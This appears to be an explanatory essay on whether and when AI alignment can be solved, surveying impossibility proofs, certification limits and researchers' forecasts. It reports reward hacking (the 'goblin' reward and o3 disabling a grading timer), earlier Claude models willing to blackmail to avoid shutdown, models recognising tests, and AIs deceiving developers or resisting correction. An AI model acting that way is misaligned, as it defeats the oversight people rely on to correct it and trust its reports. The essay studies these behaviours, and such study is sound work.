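# Separating disagreement about when AI alignment will be solved from disagreement about whether it can be

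## Background: whether, when, and in time

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Some people who study the problem expect that nobody will solve it before dangerously capable AI arrives. They may think a solution exists but will come too late, or they may doubt that one exists. People in both groups would say no if asked whether researchers will solve alignment in time, though they disagree about whether it can be solved and perhaps about what to do.

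### What alignment is, by way of goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before, and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. OpenAI had trained for this personality with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI wanted to reward a playful, nerdy style, but it unknowingly rewarded mentions of creatures too. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI later audited, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

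The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. These mentions also grew at nearly the same relative rate in responses where the personality was switched off, and OpenAI found many of them in the example texts it was using to train GPT-5.5. The company removed the reward and filtered the data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool.

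Nobody wanted the goblins, but the training that produced them worked as designed. The general reason, according to Rogero (2026) in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, is that developers can rarely score what they care about, so they score a proxy. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing a set of tests for working code. When the proxy and the real aim differ, training follows the proxy. "Reward hacking" is the usual name for behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted.

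METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that the problem can remain even when a model understands what people want. METR, a group that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program. The code o3 wrote looked up the correct answer, which the grading software had already worked out, and disabled the timer. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it said no every time. The model could describe the intention, but its training had not made it act accordingly.

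Definitions of alignment vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that a common definition refers to an AI's goals, values and behaviours, but that much research looks only at behaviour because scientists don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define alignment as a propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and add that these humans may be developers, users, a community or society as a whole.

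The words "more capable than they are" are important to the definition used here. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Someone thinking of today's chatbots and someone thinking of systems beyond human understanding could give opposite answers about alignment and both be right.

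### What is supposed to arrive, and what could go wrong

Bengio and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires AGI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes testing for this with the batteries psychologists use on people. One definition may be more demanding than the other. Anyone who uses a less demanding definition will expect AGI sooner, and so will expect less time for alignment research, even if their view of alignment is the same.

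Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in all relevant domains. *The Problem* (2025) includes economic, scientific and military domains among these. The essay is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for two decades.

AI timelines are forecasts of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. MIRI, for instance, would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two of writing, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. These forecasts concern only capabilities. How long alignment will take is a separate forecast, and a person can be confident about either one while having no idea about the other.

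An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, though here too definitions differ. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that extinction alone is too narrow because other outcomes could be about as bad, such as an oppressive regime taking permanent control of the world. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, needed a definition it could use in a forecasting question. Josh Rosenberg of the institute, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as Jhrosenberg, gives that definition as extinction, or else a world economy below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or a population below one million, lasting at least a million years and beginning before 2100. Greaves's permanent dictatorship would not count if its population and economy stayed above those thresholds.

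### Three claims about alignment

With these terms in place, the positions come down to three claims:

1. Researchers can solve alignment, and they will do it in time.
2. Researchers can solve alignment, but probably not in time.
3. Alignment may have no solution at all.

Alignment is feasible if people could solve it given unlimited time. If it is feasible, the question of timing is how long solving it would take. Solving alignment "in time" means solving it before the arrival of AI that would be catastrophic without a solution. That depends on feasibility, timing, and when such AI arrives (AI timelines).

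Each claim is close to a view that some researcher holds. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer, for its early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved*, that he had left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current strategies will be enough. Leike nearly holds this view. He reports that simple changes to training have been very effective, and he argues that people need not align superintelligence directly, because they could build a trustworthy AI researcher of about human ability and have it work on the rest. But he also calls aligning superhuman systems an unsolved problem, and warns that there may not be much time, since AI has begun to speed up AI research.

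MIRI expects a solution to come too late. It thinks there are ways in principle to build AI whose goals developers can shape and whose behaviour they can predict, but it sees this as a hope for later systems, not near-term ones. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell also believes that safe, aligned AI is possible, but he worries about incentives and doubts that companies will make their systems safe enough without regulation. So even people who agree that a solution is possible can disagree about the obstacles to it.

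In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) doubts that alignment is feasible. He argues that human values conflict and change, and that AI may itself change them. He adds that even with a fixed target, training on a finite set of examples cannot guarantee good behaviour in untested situations, and very rare failures add up when millions of people use a system. He allows that narrow, well-specified alignment problems may be solvable, but thinks a general guarantee is unattainable for AI operating in an open world.

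Three researchers could agree that "alignment will probably not be solved before AGI" for different reasons. Ana thinks AGI is 20 years away and alignment will take 40. Ben thinks alignment has no solution, so he would agree no matter when AGI arrives. Carla is optimistic about alignment and expects a solution in five years, but she expects AGI in two.

Suppose something delays AGI by ten years. Carla changes her mind, because there would then be twelve years to solve a problem she thinks will take five. Ana still agrees with the sentence, and would change her mind only if the delay were longer than twenty years. No delay would change Ben's mind. Carla belongs with Ana, since both think a solution would come too late, but Carla's pessimism comes almost entirely from her AI timeline. Telling her that alignment is easier than people suppose wouldn't make her more optimistic, because she already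 believes it.

People who expect alignment to be solved in time can also disagree widely about how much work remains. One may think alignment will take 80 years and AGI 200, while another thinks today's methods nearly suffice.

Real people's views are also less clear-cut than those of Ana, Ben and Carla. Someone may think alignment is somewhat more likely than not to have a solution, and suspect that any solution would take decades. We need probabilities to describe a mixture of views like this.

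### Forecasts, and forecasts with an "if"

A probability forecast puts a number on how likely something is. Say a woman has lost her keys, and her taxi comes in ten minutes. Her husband says there is a 10% chance that she will find them in time. If she does, this hardly shows that he was wrong, since things with a 10% chance do happen. The fair test is whether, over many forecasts, the things he rates at 10% happen about one time in ten.

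A conditional forecast gives the probability of one thing if another is true. Suppose a woman is looking for her keys before her taxi comes, and her husband and daughter each give her a 10% chance of finding them in time. Her husband is sure the keys are in the house, but the house is a mess, so his forecast conditional on the keys being there is also 10%. Her daughter is fairly sure the keys are at the office, and gives a 10% chance that they are on their hook by the front door at home, where anyone would find them at once. Her forecast conditional on the keys being in the house is therefore close to 100%.

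The husband and daughter give the same overall estimate but agree on almost nothing else. If the taxi driver agrees to wait an hour, the husband becomes much more hopeful and the daughter does not. If the keys stand for a solution to alignment and the taxi for AGI, the example shows how timing and feasibility get confused. If the keys turn out to be at the office, though, nobody will ever learn whose conditional forecast was better.

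Conditional forecasts are common in debates about AI, and people easily drop the condition when repeating them. MIRI rates the odds of aligning superintelligence as extraordinarily low if developers build it within the next decade. That forecast doesn't cover what the odds would be if they had a century. MIRI's research leaders also put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% if governments don't soon respond with aggressive policy. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8% even if alignment makes no further progress. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks the world could bring existential risk from misaligned AI down to 7% if it had the political will to coordinate internationally and invest heavily in safety. The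 two men may disagree considerably despite their similar figures, because Dalrymple assumes no further progress in alignment while Greenblatt assumes a major global effort.

### Why the difference matters

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (October 22, 2025) reported on a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Ana could sign it expecting a pause that gives researchers the extra years they need to reach that consensus. Ben could sign it too, but if he is right about alignment, the consensus may never arrive and the ban would be close to permanent. A signature therefore doesn't show which of these views the signer holds.

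Not everyone who doubts that alignment can be solved favours a ban, either. Großmann objects to treating alignment as something researchers solve once, after which development can safely resume. He warns that waiting for a solution that may never come could delay measures societies already need, and he would put the effort into making institutions more resilient to harm from AI. By contrast, extra time would clearly be useful to someone who expects a solution in 40 years, provided that researchers spent it on alignment.

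Separating these beliefs requires first defining what counts as a solution. Großmann's "no" is about general guarantees, and someone who would settle for less can answer "yes" without contradicting him. With a definition in place, one can sort public figures' claims, write "whether" and "when" as separate quantities in a probability model, and use that model to check what can be learned from existing surveys.

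An interviewer can split one overall question into its parts or ask for conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to use conditional forecasts with two groups who disagreed sharply about the danger. They looked for crux questions, the questions whose answers would most change a person's forecast of existential catastrophe. Such questions need careful wording because the same "if" can shift a forecast for more than one reason. An interviewer needs separate answers about feasibility and timing to work out what each person's view implies for slowing AI down.

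## Choosing what counts as a solution, and what impossibility proofs rule out

Ben thinks alignment has no solution. He could mean that nobody will ever prove an AI system safe in every possible situation, or that nobody will ever make one safe enough to use. The first claim could be true without the second, because people use aeroplanes and aspirin without any such proof. Until Ben says which he means, the questions of whether alignment can be solved and how long it would take have no answer.

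Researchers haven't settled on a definition either. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collected more than thirty definitions of this and closely related problems. One requires only that an AI "won't want to do bad things", while another requires that systems "with an arbitrarily high degree of intelligence remain strictly under human control".

### Four standards for a solution

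Most of what people mean by a solution lies near one of four standards. From the most demanding to the least, they are:

1. A total guarantee: a proof that a system will behave as intended on every input, for all time.
2. An accepted theory: an account of how to build aligned AI, at least in principle, that experts find convincing.
3. A trusted researcher: an AI system safe enough for people to rely on it for further alignment work.
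4. Acceptable risk: one model, in one use, with a low enough chance of serious harm.

The ranking is rough because experts could accept a theory that no company has used to build anything, and engineers could build a trustworthy AI researcher without anyone having a theory of why it is trustworthy.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith picks a standard close to the trusted researcher standard. He starts from two goals, which are to avoid a loss of control, in which AIs that seek power against their designers' and users' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet, and to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence. In his sense, people solve alignment if they achieve both goals, build superintelligent agents, and become able to draw safely on those agents' main beneficial abilities.

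Humanity could escape disaster without solving alignment. People could avoid the problem by never building superintelligent agents, or "handle" it, in Carlsmith's term, by building them but using them only for a few safe tasks, such as mathematical research. So someone who expects humanity to be fine may still think researchers won't solve alignment.

Carlsmith's definition deliberately doesn't require that people can safely build the most powerful AI possible, that they are safe forever, or that AI fully shares the values they would hold after ideal reflection. He reasons that people with safe, superintelligent help could use it on these harder problems. If the AIs tried their hardest and couldn't find a safe way to go further, humans alone wouldn't have done better.

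Alignment could be solved by his definition but too late to prevent a catastrophe, for example if one company solves it when another company's rogue AI is already loose.

An AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to help with alignment. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, from a talk at Anthropic in April 2025, Carlsmith called the safe automation of alignment research the key question for solving alignment. Leike's plan also aims to automate this research safely.

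Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) ranks possible worlds by which techniques would be enough to align AI. At level 1, AI turns out well by default. At level 2, developers need to train it carefully on human feedback. At level 5, they need AI's help to invent better ways of overseeing AI, and at level 9 they have to abandon deep learning, the approach behind today's leading models. At level 10, aligning a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Moving from level 1 to level 9 adds work, and so probably time, but only level 10 is a claim about whether alignment can be solved.

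The levels measure what it takes to align AI "well enough", which Martin reads in two ways. On the first reading, a technique has to keep working however intelligent AI becomes. On the second, it only has to work on AI capable enough to reduce the overall danger, for example by doing alignment research or improving cyberdefence. Someone could put the problem at level 10 on the first reading and level 5 on the second without changing their mind about any fact.

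### Why no checker works on every program

Most proofs that alignment is impossible rest on a result about ordinary computer programs. Take this one:

```
for all positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n > 2:
    if a^n + b^n = c^n:
        delete_all_files()
```

Suppose a program searches for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and deletes every file on the computer if it finds them. Someone who ran it in 1980 would have seen nothing go wrong, but couldn't have been sure that nothing ever would. Pierre de Fermat claimed in about 1637 that no such numbers exist, but nobody proved it until Andrew Wiles did in the 1990s. The program was always harmless, but no amount of testing could have established this.

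No checker can settle such questions automatically for every program. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this is impossible even for a simpler question, whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a checker always answered this correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the result. If the checker's output is "stops", the program loops forever, and if the output is "runs forever", the program stops. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

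In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) compare the checker to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will ever have a sequel. The catalogue works until an author looks up her own book and decides to do the opposite of what it lists.

The result about stopping leads to a result about harm. Take any program that can't touch the files itself, and add a line after it:

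```
run(any_program)
delete_all_files()
```

The computer reaches the second line only if the first program stops. A perfect checker for file deletion would therefore also be a perfect checker for stopping, which Turing ruled out. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable, meaning that no single method answers them correctly in every case.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that the same holds for almost any question about what programs do. Rice's theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as whether the program ever harms anyone. It doesn't apply to questions about how a program is written, such as whether its code is under a hundred lines long.

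An undecidable question can still have a known answer in a particular case. Wiles's proof, for example, showed that the Fermat program is harmless. A checker that never approves a dangerous program is also easy to write, as long as it may reject safe ones. For instance, it could approve only programs written in a language that has no way to delete files. It would reject the Fermat program despite its being harmless, but no program it approved could delete files.

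### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this argument to AI. They imagine a perfect system for containing a superintelligence, in which one part checks whether running the AI would harm people and another blocks it if so. They replace file deletion with a command that harms humans. Since a perfect harm checker would also solve Turing's stopping problem, the containment system can't exist.

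Turing's and Rice's results are about all programs, so they don't directly apply to a superintelligence, which is one program. Alfonseca and colleagues apply them by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. If so, predicting what it will do includes predicting what arbitrary programs will do.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, disputes this assumption. It points out that engineers want to know about the particular program they have written, and that they could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. A person with a pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program too, but people have reasons for choosing what they work on.

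Alfonseca and colleagues had considered and rejected restricted programs. They accept that engineers can prove things about software for scheduling trains, but they think that AI meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change can't be so limited. They may be right, but this is a judgement about what useful AI needs, and the theorem doesn't support it. CSER concedes that complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice.

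The containment proof rules out only a total guarantee. Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best case is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful. They note that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they say computability theory can't settle this.

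*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes a related argument, drawing on Turing and on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of proof, that sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable. That may be so, but people can know important things about behaviour they can't predict. For example, everyone knows that a strong chess program's next move will be legal, even though hardly anyone can guess what it will be.

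### Designing a system around its proof

Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem but draw a hopeful conclusion from it. They argue that if no method can tell whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, developers should build AIs from parts they have proved to be aligned, combining them in ways that preserve the proof, instead of building arbitrary AIs and hoping to check them afterwards.

A simple neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it always stops. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and in principle someone could check them all. This is hopeless in practice even for a 300-bit input, which is shorter than forty letters of text, because there are more possible inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

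Their more practical proposal is a filter. A second program, the judge, inspects each answer before it leaves the system. If the answer fails, the system gives a harmless default instead. Any answer from the network that gets out has therefore passed the judge, whatever is going on inside the network. The network does have to stop, because the judge can only inspect a finished answer.

Melo and colleagues have shown that a total guarantee isn't self-contradictory, at least relative to a judge. They say the main practical obstacle is writing a judge that can recognise, for any possible output, whether it is what people want, and nobody has one that covers everything people care about.

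*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, discusses another problem, which agents raise. An agent runs a model repeatedly in a loop, acting on each result. The loop may never stop, even if each run is certain to, and a judge that approves outputs one at a time may miss their combined effect. Limiting the number of steps guarantees that the agent stops. Melo and colleagues note that this makes it possible to determine whether the agent is aligned, but doesn't make it aligned.

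Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that such a proof covers only one fixed system. If an AI can rewrite itself, a proof about today's version may not hold for tomorrow's. He shows that, where some rewrites would destroy safety, no general method can tell in advance which ones will. Adding a second AI as supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor able to check everything the first one does would need checking too. A lasting guarantee is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

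Gumbau Mezquita says that a system without permission to rewrite itself isn't AGI, but this follows from his definition, which requires AGI to be capable of open-ended self-modification. More common definitions require AGI to match people at cognitive tasks, which such a system might do. He also says his result doesn't show that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

Both sides agree that restricting an AI system can make it provably safe. They disagree about whether anyone would still want the restricted system, which is not a mathematical question. If a company can build better AI by letting its AI modify itself, it may not accept the restriction, and then a provably safe alternative won't help much.

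### What tests can establish, and what takes too long

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, considers three properties people would want in any procedure for certifying AI: soundness (it never passes a misaligned system), completeness (it never fails an aligned one), and tractability (roughly, the time it takes doesn't grow unmanageably as systems get bigger). She argues that no procedure can have all three if alignment means behaving correctly on an unlimited range of inputs.

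She illustrates this with a simple machine that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a hidden threshold and 0 otherwise. The machine counts as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95% of numbers, that is, if its threshold is 0.05 or lower. A machine with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for numbers between 0.04 and 0.06.

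Suppose an inspector tests both machines on nine numbers, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and both output 1 every time. Passing both would certify a misaligned machine, while failing both would wrongly deny an aligned machine its certificate.

More tests reduce the problem but never eliminate it. With n tests and the dividing line in the worst place, a careful inspector must wrongly fail every aligned machine whose threshold lies in some interval at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. That is 1/20 of the whole range for nine tests and 1/2,000 for 999. The problem is worse for large neural networks, because the number of separate regions where behaviour could change grows much faster than any practical number of tests.

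This argument assumes that the inspector learns about a machine only by trying inputs. Anyone who opened it up and read the threshold would know the answer immediately. Developers can likewise read every number in a neural network, but Agarwal has a separate argument for that case. Checking even simple properties of standard networks is NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can be fast on every case. For systems able to run any program, Rice's theorem makes the check undecidable. Agarwal notes that today's language models aren't strictly in that group, because their context and numerical precision are limited. Only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

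NP-hardness limits how fast a computer can complete a check. It doesn't count against feasibility, because people with unlimited time could finish the check, although some checks might take billions of years. This running time is different from the years researchers need to solve alignment, but in both cases people can mistake "not soon enough" for "never".

Agarwal also shows that any two of the three properties can be achieved together, and she uses this to identify what to work on. Giving up speed allows exact proofs about small networks, such as those in embedded controllers. Giving up full coverage allows proofs about a limited range of inputs. Giving up soundness leaves statistical evidence, which is what all current alignment evaluations provide.

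To try this out, she trained a network with 32 hidden units to keep its output at 0.5 or above over a square region of inputs. She then used a method that calculates guaranteed bounds from the network's internal numbers. The method proved the property for a box covering 49% of the region but was inconclusive for a box covering 64%. The proof covers infinitely many inputs without testing them one by one. Partial guarantees are therefore possible, though this network is tiny compared with a chatbot.

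### Arguments aimed at lower standards

Yampolskiy asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He focuses on what he considers the likely worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because a solution for that case would also handle easier ones. But easier cases might have solutions even if the hardest one has none. He accepts that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable, and he leaves the cases in between for future work.

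He concludes that people can have "Safer AI" but never AI that is 100% safe. This concerns only the total guarantee. He extends his argument to lower standards by adding that partial safety doesn't exist when humanity's existence is at stake. That is a view about what people should accept, and it is open to challenge. Most people would sacrifice a great deal to cut a one-in-two chance of extinction to one in a million, even though both leave humanity only partly safe.

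Yampolskiy also complains that nobody has proved the control problem solvable. That is true, but it doesn't prove the problem unsolvable. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who noticed that people sometimes call something "impossible" because they have a mathematical proof from stated assumptions, and sometimes because "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky wrote that his own uses were all of the latter kind. Such an opinion can be well founded, but unlike a proof, it can be overturned by new ideas.

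*The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents a more ambitious theorem that, under general conditions, any proof that perfect safety is impossible also applies when people tolerate a small amount of error. If the theorem holds, accepting very few failures instead of none doesn't always avoid the impossibility result. Tolerating some error lowers the standard a system has to meet, but the proof still covers the same systems. If the original proof is about arbitrary systems, so is the new one, and developers can still look for a particular system that they can show to be good enough.

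### Großmann's three claims

Großmann argues that alignment is ill-defined, that it is unsolvable where people do define it, and that solving it wouldn't be enough for safety. An interviewer should record these claims separately, because only the second is directly about whether alignment can be solved.

Großmann begins his case that alignment is ill-defined by arguing that hindsight can change whether an act counts as aligned. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. By the standards of the time, this would have seemed perfectly aligned. If transformers later caused terrible harm, someone judging by results would have to call the same act misaligned. Großmann concludes that people must decide in advance what AI should be aligned to, but he doubts they can, because human values conflict and change.

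Some philosophers propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process, which wouldn't require everyone to share the same values. Großmann finds this more plausible than a single correct set of values, but objects that someone must then define a fair process. His objection is strongest against people who want AI to embody human values in general, and weaker against a definition based on what developers or users intend. For example, METR didn't need a theory of human values to see that o3 had gone against its user's wishes when it disabled the timer.

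Großmann's view on whether alignment is solvable relies partly on results from Agarwal and from Alfonseca and colleagues. He acknowledges that these are worst-case results, which leave the question open for restricted systems. He discusses one ambitious proposal for such systems, "Guaranteed Safe AI", which would combine a model of the world, a specification of safety and a verifier. The guarantee would be only as good as the model of the world, and he thinks an accurate model is a lot to assume in a changing environment.

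Großmann's argument about rare failures does apply to the lower standards. If each use of a system has an independent one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. In a billion uses there would be about a thousand failures. He adds that failures may not stay separate, since an AI that can copy itself could spread a single fault, and that competition may favour systems that behave worse. A risk that is acceptable in one use may therefore be unacceptable over many uses. For the same reason, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats a 99.9% score on a safety test as less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed.

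How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. A thousand unwanted goblins would do no harm. A thousand pieces of bad medical advice would do a lot, but society could recover. One successful seizure of power might be permanent. The argument is strongest for irreversible failures, where developers need either an extremely low failure rate or a way to catch mistakes before they become permanent.

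Nayebi (2026) reaches a similar view mathematically in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*. When there are very many possible situations and few samples, training will miss some rare situations where mistakes are harmful, so some reward hacking is inevitable. He recommends concentrating oversight on the situations most critical for safety instead of spreading it evenly.

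He also proposes a more modest target, corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off. He concludes in his summary of this work, *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, that aligning AI to all human values is intractable. Corrigibility is narrow enough for him to prove guarantees about it and bound its chance of failure. It suits the trusted-researcher standard well, because people could fix many of the faults in a corrigible system.

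Großmann's remaining claim is that aligned systems can still form a harmful society. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues on models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Organisations of several AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents, but did worse on ethical criteria. He admits that nobody had shown the individual agents to be perfectly aligned. Even if he is right that alignment isn't enough, it could still be entirely solvable.

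### A test for verbal disagreement

When two people disagree about whether alignment is possible, an interviewer can ask them both about the same standard. For example, given unlimited time, could anyone prove that a superintelligence will behave as intended on every input, forever? Or could anyone build an AI researcher that people would be right to trust with alignment work? The interviewer should also specify how capable the AI is and how widely people will use it, since what counts as an acceptable risk is different for a tic-tac-toe program than for a system with a billion users.

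If two people agree about which standards can be met, they disagree only about what counts as a solution. If both think a total guarantee is impossible but only one thinks a trusted AI researcher is possible, they disagree about feasibility and can begin to discuss what evidence would justify that trust.

Two people may also agree about everything humanity could achieve, but disagree about how much of it is needed before anyone builds superintelligence. One might be content with a trusted researcher, while the other, like Yampolskiy, insists on complete safety. This is also a real disagreement, but about how much risk to take.

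Ben's case shows why an interviewer should do this before asking about dates. No delay seemed able to change his answer. Suppose he meant that a total guarantee is impossible, but thinks researchers could build a trustworthy AI researcher in 30 years. If he expects AGI in 20, he is in the same position as Ana by the second standard, and a delay of more than ten years would change his answer.

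## Sorting public positions by what they claim

In September 2026, Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that nobody has a reliable way to align AI systems. According to Fortune (2026), he said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". This is a claim about current methods, and it doesn't imply that alignment has no solution. Someone could agree with Marks and still think that a reliable method is two years away.

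Five questions help to avoid this kind of mistake:

1. What would count as success?
2. Could anyone achieve it, given unlimited time?
3. Could today's methods achieve it?
4. How long would it take?
5. If an attempt fails, can people try again?

People easily confuse what today's methods can do with what is possible at all. In 1980, for example, no known method could prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but a proof was possible.

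The questions of how much time there is and how many tries are allowed also need separate answers, because there can be plenty of either without the other. A bomb disposal officer, for example, might have a year to study a bomb but only one try at defusing it.

Whoever fills in the answers should record only what the person said and when, and enter "not stated" for any question the person didn't address. Guessing from the tone or the title is risky. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike says he has never been more optimistic about alignment. In November 2025, his Anthropic colleague Evan Hubinger published the similarly titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which explains why he is still very worried.

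### A solution that has to work first time

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Before the list begins, he denies that alignment is impossible, though people often take him to mean that it is. He thinks that if a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turned out to work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

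Yudkowsky compares alignment research to the history of neural networks. Each unit in a network applies a small function to the number it receives. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that works badly when there are many layers. A much better function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. It is simple, but researchers took decades to discover its value. Yudkowsky fears that people will face superintelligence with alignment methods like the sigmoid, before they discover simple ones that work much better.

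Yudkowsky would settle for an AGI that could carry out one engineering task big enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AGI, with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Yampolskiy, who insists on complete safety and thinks it can never be achieved, would reject such a system. Both men sound hopeless about alignment, but Yudkowsky thinks his much lower standard is out of reach for now, not forever.

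Yudkowsky believes that people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but he expects them to have neither. Once one developer has AI that could destroy the world, he thinks five others will have it within about two years, so even a careful first developer can't wait long. He adds that a shortage of either time or retries would be alarming by itself.

In *The Problem*, MIRI sets a higher standard, which is to robustly direct superintelligent AI at the objectives people intend. MIRI hopes this is possible in principle but not with today's methods, because training adjusts how a system behaves without letting developers choose or check the goals behind the behaviour. It compares training to evolution, which favoured people who ate well and gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food that stopped serving them well once junk food existed.

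Yudkowsky and MIRI both rely heavily on the argument that nobody can repeat the first attempt on a dangerous system. Developers normally improve AI by letting it fail and then correcting it. For example, OpenAI noticed the goblins, found the reward responsible and removed it. If the same training had produced an AI that was able and inclined to take over the world, OpenAI might never have had the chance to train another.

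Developers can practise on weaker systems, whose failures people survive, but some problems may appear only in more capable ones. For example, an AI can't fool its developers about its aims until it can work out what they are checking. Yudkowsky supposes that this kind of deception comes about midway in the order in which alignment problems appear. If so, about half the problems of aligning superintelligence would first appear after AI had begun to deceive the people looking for them.

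MIRI adds that an AI with the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, since correction would replace that goal. So people might survive a failure and still not get a second try.

One reply is that no single step has to be very large. Leike expects a series of small improvements to lead from today's models to an AI that can do alignment research, which would let developers adjust their safeguards as they go. Aligning each new model would still be a first attempt, but the model would be much like the one before it.

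Hubinger suggests that researchers can deliberately train a model to be misaligned in a way they understand, which gives them extra tries at finding and fixing such faults. He calls these models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people.

Hubinger accepts that developers may eventually have to get a training run right without being able to check the result, but he hopes that practice with model organisms will have prepared them. Yudkowsky had already argued that such practice would require researchers to foresee all the important problems, reproduce them in weaker systems, and find fixes that still worked in stronger ones.

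The disagreement is largely about how much changes between the last system that can fail harmlessly and the first that can't. Leike's reply is a good one if the change is small, but nobody can be sure it will be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as a limitation of its own safety assessment, that relevant capabilities and propensities may change suddenly as models grow.

The no-retries argument is a reason to think that people need to know a great deal before they attempt alignment, and learning it may take longer than they have. It doesn't count against feasibility, because one try might be enough for people who had the textbook from the future that Yudkowsky imagines.

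### Getting AI to do the research

The main argument for expecting a solution sooner is that AI can do much of the research, which is why Leike wants to build a trustworthy AI researcher. He argues that if humans could work out how to align superintelligence, an AI researcher of human ability could too. This assumes that alignment is feasible, so it would not persuade Ben.

Leike's evidence that such a researcher is close comes partly from automated audits. One AI model plays out a scenario designed to tempt the model being tested, for example by casting it as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and another judges the tested model's behaviour. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the company's May models, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Earlier models had often been willing to blackmail people to avoid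 being shut down, but the rate fell to almost zero after some fairly simple additions to the training.

A model might behave well in an audit only because it recognises that it is being tested. Leike's team found a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, and removed it. The resulting model recognised tests less often and misbehaved less, so Leike thinks test recognition explains only a small part of the improvement.

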